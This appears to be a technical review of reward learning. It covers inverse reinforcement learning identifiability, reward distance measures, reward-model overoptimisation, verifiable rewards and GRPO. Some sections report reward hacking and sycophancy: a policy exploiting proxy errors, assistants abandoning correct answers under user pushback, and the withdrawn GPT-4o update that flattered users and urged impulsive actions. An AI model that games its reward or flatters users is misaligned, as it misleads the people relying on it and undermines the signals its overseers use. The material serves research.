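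$$R(s, a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s'),$$

where $s$ is a state and $v$ can assign any number to each state. Choosing $v$ amounts to choosing how much future reward the demonstrator expects from each state. With 20 cells and 4 actions, the reward has 80 unknown values. The policy supplies only 60 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. That leaves 20 values free, one for each cell.

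If the designer first moves left in a room, the learner can't tell whether the designer likes the cell on the left or likes where it leads. A second room with the same cells but different connections can help. If the designer now moves right, the cell on the left was probably only a way to reach the door. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transitions or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive form of the condition, in which identification fails if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same new function.

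A known deadline can replace a second environment as a source of information about the reward, because a person behaves differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues showed this for a reward that does not change over time. If moves have predictable results, the person can stay put at the start, and every cell is at most $d$ moves from there, then knowing the person's policy at every step of a run of $d + 1$ steps determines the reward, again up to a constant.

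These proofs assume that the learner knows the policy exactly. With limited data, small errors in the estimated policy can become large errors in the reward if the two environments are too similar. The proofs also assume that the learner knows how the person turns goals into actions.

### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that last assumption. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which is the process, biases included, that turns the reward into a policy. The learner sees only the policy, and several different combinations of reward and planner would lead the designer to take route B.

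| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best route | The intended reward |
| Does what the designer does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the designer makes, 0 for any other |
| Picks the worst route | The intended reward with every sign reversed |

The last pair describes somebody who wants to walk on the rug and never reach the door, but fails as badly as possible. Demonstrations in more rooms would not help, because each planner can be defined to match the designer's behaviour in all of them. Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A robot that must allow for every reward therefore has no safe policy. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward.

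When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A few extra lines can turn any such program into one for a degenerate pair, such as the second in the table, by running the planner on the reward, keeping the resulting policy, and attaching a reward of zero. The shortest program for the degenerate pair is therefore never much longer than the one for the sensible pair. Reversing every sign also takes very little code.

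They also conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. Their evidence includes disagreements between cultures about which behaviour is rational. Without the conjecture, simplicity doesn't favour the degenerate pairs by much, but it doesn't rule them out either. The same trick would produce absurd rivals to a physical theory made up of laws and starting conditions, so near-ties in program length may be a general problem for this measure of simplicity.

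Armstrong and Mindermann hope that modest assumptions would be enough to infer the designer's intent, and their proof is consistent with this. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed reward. It also rules out a designer who wants nothing, because no behaviour could then be better than chance.

More ordinary explanations are harder to tell apart. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that the odds are in her favour. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and neither explanation requires a strange planner. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which is right, but only if the observer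 assumes that her goal is the same and that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

Some researchers have tried to learn how the demonstrator plans, along with the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. One version started from a roughly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the data. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's planning errors reduced accuracy more than its flexibility improved it.

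A learner that knows a person's bias can infer more about their reward from a mistake than from rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whatever their reward, so their behaviour reveals nothing about that reward. An optimist takes the risk and heads for whichever side has the larger reward, so a learner that knows about the optimism can infer which side the person prefers.

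Modest assumptions can therefore rule out absurd goals, but inferring fine details, such as the exact size of the rug penalty, requires a fairly accurate model of the person.

### Errors in the model of the person

Jeon and colleagues warn that learning from people can produce a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand if the assumed model of their behavior is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which errors the standard models can tolerate. A learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds a reward with the right optimal policies if, in every state, the demonstrator's most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones. The learner can be wrong about the amount of noise, which can even vary from state to state. For example, if the designer is twice as reliable as the learner assumes, the inferred weights will be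 twice as large as they should be, but route B will still be best.

The same models are not robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose the designer does not discount and demonstrates route B, but the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.8. The learner calculates that the door's value shrinks to $0.328g$ by the sixth step and that the penalties for the six steps add up to $3.69s$. Since the designer went to the door instead of staying put, the learner infers that $g \ge 11.3s$. The true value is $10s$, so the learner has ruled out the intended reward. If the robot then plans without discounting, it will make an 11-step trip to the door, which the designer would consider too long to be worthwhile. The models are equally sensitive to wrong assumptions about the environment's transitions.

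### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To measure such errors, researchers need a way to compare two rewards. If they train a policy on each, a bad result might come from the training rather than the reward, and it would apply only to the environment they used. Comparing the reward values directly is also misleading, because doubling every reward changes all the values but not the best policy.

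EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, first removes any shaping from each reward:

$$\tilde{R}(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Adding a potential-based shaping term to $R$ does not change $\tilde{R}$, because the extra terms cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, which removes differences in scale. The distance is $\sqrt{(1 - \rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

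As a simplified example, treat each of the robot's three routes as a single action and give them equal weight.

| Reward | Returns for A, B and staying put | Distance from the intended reward | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values doubled | 0, 8, 0 | 0 | B |
| Rug penalty halved | 3, 4, 0 | 0.39 | B |
| Rug penalty missing | 6, 4, 0 | 0.64 | A |

The halved penalty leads to the right choice here, but its distance is still positive because it gives crossing the rug a much higher value than staying put. The robot would therefore cross the rug if somebody blocked route B. The distance also depends on the sample. If the sample included only route B and staying put, the reward with no rug penalty would have a distance of 0.

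Gleave and colleagues proved that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits how much the best policy for one can lose under the other. The bound holds even in environments with different transition dynamics, but it is weak if the sample used to compute the distance rarely includes the transitions that the policies use.

The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be above zero when they lead to the same behaviour. This happens with the intended and learned rewards on the wet floor with a 20% chance of slipping. STARC (standardised reward comparison), which Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) introduced, uses the environment's transition probabilities to remove such differences. It then rescales the rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them, which is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies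 in the same order.

STARC's distance between two rewards gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from using one in place of the other. If one reward favours a change of policy, the loss under the other is at most a constant times the distance, relative to the range of possible returns. Some such change always causes a loss of at least a smaller constant times the distance, so a large distance means that a serious mistake is possible. Both bounds apply only to the environment whose transitions were used to calculate the distance.

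Both methods need two rewards that a computer can evaluate, so they cannot measure how far a learned reward is from an intended reward that nobody has written down. They are useful for comparing two learned rewards, for experiments in which the researchers hide a known reward from the learner, and for proofs. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) used STARC distances to show that a very small error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the learned reward.

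This can happen when the learner assumes the wrong discount factor. A learner that assumes a discount factor $\gamma_2$ can add a shaping term $\gamma_2 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to its reward without changing any of its predictions. If the person's discount factor is $\gamma_1$, the added term equals a proper shaping term plus a remainder of $(\gamma_2 - \gamma_1)\Phi(s')$. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough $\Phi$ makes the remainder bigger than the true reward. This is a worst case. The demonstrations don't rule out such a $\Phi$, but an algorithm that favours small reward values would be unlikely to choose it.

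## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a learned preference model?

A few errors in a learned reward model may do little harm if people only use it to rank ordinary outputs. Training a policy on it is riskier because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those the model scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a preference model scores responses well, except that it gives a huge score to one bad response in every 1,000. A test on random pairs would hardly detect the fault, since only about one pair in 500 contains such a response. But if the model picks the best of 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that they include at least one of these bad responses, and the model will then pick one. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the policy can learn to produce such responses every time.

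Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the term overoptimisation for training that raises the proxy reward so far that performance on the true objective falls. They relate it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Random error alone can't explain the harm. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. Responses that score 3 then have an average quality of 1.5, which is lower than their score but still higher than the average quality of 1 for responses that score 2.

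A fall in quality needs another cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mainly that the policy produces outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the preference model may learn to reward length. The policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer improves them.

### Gold and proxy reward models

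Measuring this decline with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. In each pair of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

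They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. This changes which response the user gets but leaves the policy as it was. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold reward, set to zero for the starting policy, followed these curves:

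$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The table shows the best-of-$n$ curve for illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Responses per prompt ($n$) | Gold reward |
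|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | about $10^{44}$ | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 10$. Nobody could sample enough responses to reach even the peak with this proxy. With a worse proxy, where $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at $d = 2$, or about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, where $d$ is about 3.2.

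The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly after its peak than the best-of-$n$ curve. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, gold reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. The formula fails close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

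Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but collecting four times as many improved it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence of a general rule.

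The experiment also leaves out failures caused by wrong labels. Human judges sometimes prefer a response that is not what they want, whereas the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

### What later experiments added

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the mean, so searching harder brings smaller and smaller gains. The data impose a similar limit, since $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and contain no information about any others. For a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain satisfies

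$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is about 7.6, so a KL divergence above 7.6 cannot raise the limit. Doubling the data would raise it by only about 4%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that each proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a practically indistinguishable fit, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. The pattern still held, with a slightly looser fit, when a third of the labels were randomly reversed. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses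 without training a policy and used no human labels, so nobody yet knows whether the law holds for ordinary RLHF.

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it also occurs in methods such as DPO that train the policy directly on comparisons, sometimes during the first pass through the data. Policy size does seem to matter for these methods. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. In DPO the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, so a larger policy may help for the same reason that a larger reward model does.

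### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

A designer might hope for a proxy that is too simple to be exactly right but can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined whether such proxies exist. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ gets opposite rankings from them:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

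A proxy reward is unhackable if switching from one policy to another never raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. An unhackable proxy can still give two policies the same return when one has a higher true return.

In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, and the owner values each at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

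In the rug example with half the intended rug penalty, the proxy is unhackable among the three fixed options because it only breaks a tie between crossing the rug and staying put. This result changes if the robot can also act at random, for example by flipping a coin between route B and staying put.

| Policy | Intended return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A: straight across the rug | 0 | 3 |
| B: around the rug | 4 | 4 |
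| C: stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between B and C | 2 | 2 |

Route A scores higher than the coin flip under the proxy, but the designer prefers the coin flip. Under the intended reward, route A is worth the same as a policy that never takes route B. Under the proxy, it is worth the same as a policy that takes route B 75% of the time and otherwise stays put. The two rewards therefore disagree on whether route A is better than a policy that takes route B more than 0% but less than 75% of the time, as the coin flip does.

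This argument works for any policy that the two rewards match to different mixtures of the best and worst policies. Unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value, an unhackable proxy must therefore match every policy to the same mixture as the true reward does, which means ranking all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that this also holds among only nearly optimal policies, or among only nearly deterministic ones. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of policies that behave differently, but a neural network can adjust its probabilities continuously, so its policies are not limited to such a list.

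A learned preference model is therefore almost certainly hackable, but training on it won't necessarily go wrong. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the resulting loss is small and the policies are unlikely to arise. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. It is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters if the dishwashing reward ranks that policy too low. They suggest using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

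*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. In the best-of-$n$ example, the true reward starts to decline at $d = 5$ but falls below its starting value only beyond $d = 10$.

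### Length and sycophancy

Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones, but they don't give a rate. They also describe a second way this could happen. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may use length as a sign of quality, and training then makes answers longer but no more informative.

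More evidence exists on sycophancy, the tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on a text if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised or changed it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

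"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human judgements encourage models to agree with users. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and then predicted the judges' choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Judges also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

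Training can turn a slight preference among judges into a near-certainty, even when the preference model predicts their choices correctly. If judges choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap between their scores is $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's odds of giving the agreeable response by $e^{0.24/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, that factor is about 120, so a policy that started by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 99% of the time.

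When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic version of the same preference model by giving it a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Best-of-$n$ sampling with this version selected more truthful responses, so the original version had ranked some truthful responses lower than the same model did when prompted differently.

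*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred responses in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Preference data can therefore encourage sycophancy, but how much depends on the dataset, the topic and whether the user is right.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

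On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

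OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift.

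OpenAI's tests before the release failed to stop it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but this trial was a poor safeguard because its metrics included thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

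This is a rare public account of a reward failure in a widely used product, but OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The company did not publish the weights of the signals or a comparison of models trained with and without user ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much those ratings contributed.

### How well the remedies work

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty acted much like stopping training early. It raised the proxy reward at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward but cannot raise that peak, and the designer still has to guess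 where it is. The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it doesn't give a usable number for a particular model.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raise the peak. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, increasing the proxy's size hardly changed $\alpha$ but steadily lowered $\beta$.

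Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did to avoid the endless rallies in Pong. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and each round starts the curve afresh, the final gold reward is

$$d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d$ about 2.7, one round gives 1.36, four give 3.24 and eight give 4.18. Going from four rounds to eight adds about half as much as going from one to four. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it assumes the coefficients stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes experiments by Wolf and colleagues that showed the same general pattern, in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation but with diminishing gains.

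An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. In the earlier example, where noise and quality had equal variance, a response that scores 3 would have an average quality of 2.4, up from 1.5. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors, which averaging cannot remove. One of the ensemble studies that Aouad and colleagues cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists other approaches, such as estimating the reward model's uncertainty and merging several models into one.

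### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. One such benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must give the one correct response a higher score than three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

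*RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models, each picking the best of 16 responses on seven other tests. The models' average results on those tests correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. Scores on an earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also correlated with gains from best-of-$n$ sampling on code and mathematics.

The results of training were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows four of the 17 reward models. Its best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

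| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a different model (Llama Instruct) | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on the policy's starting model | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same, with a high learning rate and three passes through the data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. Nine reward models with the same lineage as the policy and suitable training prompts had benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. A very low benchmark score was a useful warning, but score differences between decent reward models predicted almost nothing about how well the trained policy would perform.

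Training for too long probably doesn't explain the poor results, since Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each setup. They point instead to a mismatch between the policy and the reward model's starting model, or between the prompts used to train the policy and the reward model. Best-of-16 sampling is less demanding because the policy stays fixed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several earlier evaluations also separated a reward model's accuracy from the performance of the policy trained on it. An accurate reward model also doesn't ensure that a policy learns quickly, since the spread of its scores matters too.

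Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the top-ranked reward model's training recipe to build a new reward model from the same model family as the policy, rather than download the top-ranked one and train on it directly.

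## What makes a reward verifiable, and how does training on one work?

A preference model becomes unreliable when the policy writes text unlike the model's training data. A program that compares an answer with the correct one has no training data, so it applies the same test to every response, although the test itself may have gaps that a policy can exploit. In the simplest case, the program returns

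$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if response } y \text{ to prompt } x \text{ passes the check,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The script tests whether the robot is at the door and the rug is untouched. It gives route B a 1 and the other two options a 0. But a 40-step route to the door that avoids the rug also scores 1, although its intended return is 10 − 40 = −30. If the designer cares about route length, the script needs a step limit.

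A check would test only whether the simulated walker had crossed a finish line, unlike the hand-written reward, so crawling across would earn the same score as running. The policy can learn methods that the designer never thought of, including some that the designer would dislike.

### Five kinds of checker

In games, the check follows from the rules. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It had no examples of human play and received no reward for capturing pieces. A win guarantees only that the agent beat this opponent under these rules, which is little evidence of skill if the opponent is weak. In self-play, though, the opponent improves along with the agent. People still had to program the rules of each game and decide how to score chess games that went on too long,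 which they counted as draws.

The usual checker for mathematics compares the model's final answer with a stored one. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, used this method on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The checker tests whether the last number in the response matches the stored answer. People had to write the 7,473 training problems, their answers and the rule for finding the number.

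A matching answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) illustrates this with scheduling problems that ask for the largest set of activities a person can fit in. A model can find the right size but the wrong set, so the researchers used problems with a single best solution and checked both. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), two scores for the quality of the written reasoning fell on some tasks during training. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, one score rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and the other from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The researchers suspect that reasoning improves when a task is too hard to solve without it.

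For code, the checker runs the program on test cases. Passing guarantees the right output only on those inputs. If the tests for a sorting function contain only lists without repeated numbers, a program that sorts correctly but deletes duplicates will pass. To catch the error, someone has to think of adding a list with repeated numbers.

Proof assistants give the strongest guarantee. These programs accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, so a lucky guess cannot pass. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs for a proof assistant called Lean, and solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the original problem. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and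 a small mistake in translation can make the formal statement easier to prove than the original, or false. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 if the translator declares both numbers as natural numbers.

Format rules check the form of a response. About half of the training prompts in *Tulu 3* contained an instruction that a short program could check, such as a minimum length. Passing shows only that the response has the required feature, so 400 words of nonsense would pass a 400-word minimum. Format rules are the closest of the five to an ordinary hand-written reward because they prescribe what the response must look like.

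### The first models trained this way

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3*, although researchers had already used answer matching to train models on mathematics. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a checker that gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 for any other. The team used PPO on about 30,000 prompts, starting from models already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

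The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, and its average over all tests rose by 0.4 points. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Adding a reward model's score to the checker's reward gave worse results on GSM8K than using the checker alone. Models that moved too far from their starting point usually did worse on average across all the tests, and even a perfect arithmetic checker does not protect a model's other skills.

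DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got much larger gains from the same kind of reward, as it reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The company suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on the sum of two rewards with equal weight:

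- an accuracy reward, from matching the final answer in mathematics or running test cases on code;
- a format reward, for placing the reasoning between a pair of tags.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated training.

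Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try alternative methods, although it was not directly rewarded for any of this. Accuracy also jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, so not all of the gain came from the reward.

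The reward also didn't measure readability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek used further training stages with other rewards to produce the released model, DeepSeek-R1.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. By September 2026, RLVR had become the "post-training method of choice" for drawing out reasoning in language models, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), which cites technical reports published that year by Microsoft AI, Kimi and DeepSeek. Plesner and colleagues add that its use has spread from mathematics and code to tasks that a model grades against a rubric. The developers of the leading commercial models have not released full details of their training,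 so outsiders cannot tell how much of it relies on program checks.

### Group relative policy optimisation

A checker produces only a pass or a fail, which the training algorithm has to turn into a change in the policy. PPO, the algorithm used in InstructGPT and Tülu 3, compares each reward with a prediction from a second network, the value model. This network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Accurate prediction is also difficult when the only reward comes at the end, because the value model has to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right.

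Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed and used for DeepSeek-R1, drops the value model and compares several answers to the same question with each other. One update works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to a question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, $\bar{r}$, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma_r$. The result is the answer's advantage:

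$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}.$$

4. It adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the policy writes 8 answers and 2 are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and here the two correct answers total +3.46 and the six wrong ones −3.46.

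| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success in a group gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero. The size of the reward makes no difference, because giving 10 points for a correct answer, as Tülu 3 does, instead of 1 would make both the numerator and the standard deviation ten times as large. Every token in an answer shares the answer's advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

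The full objective limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy:

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

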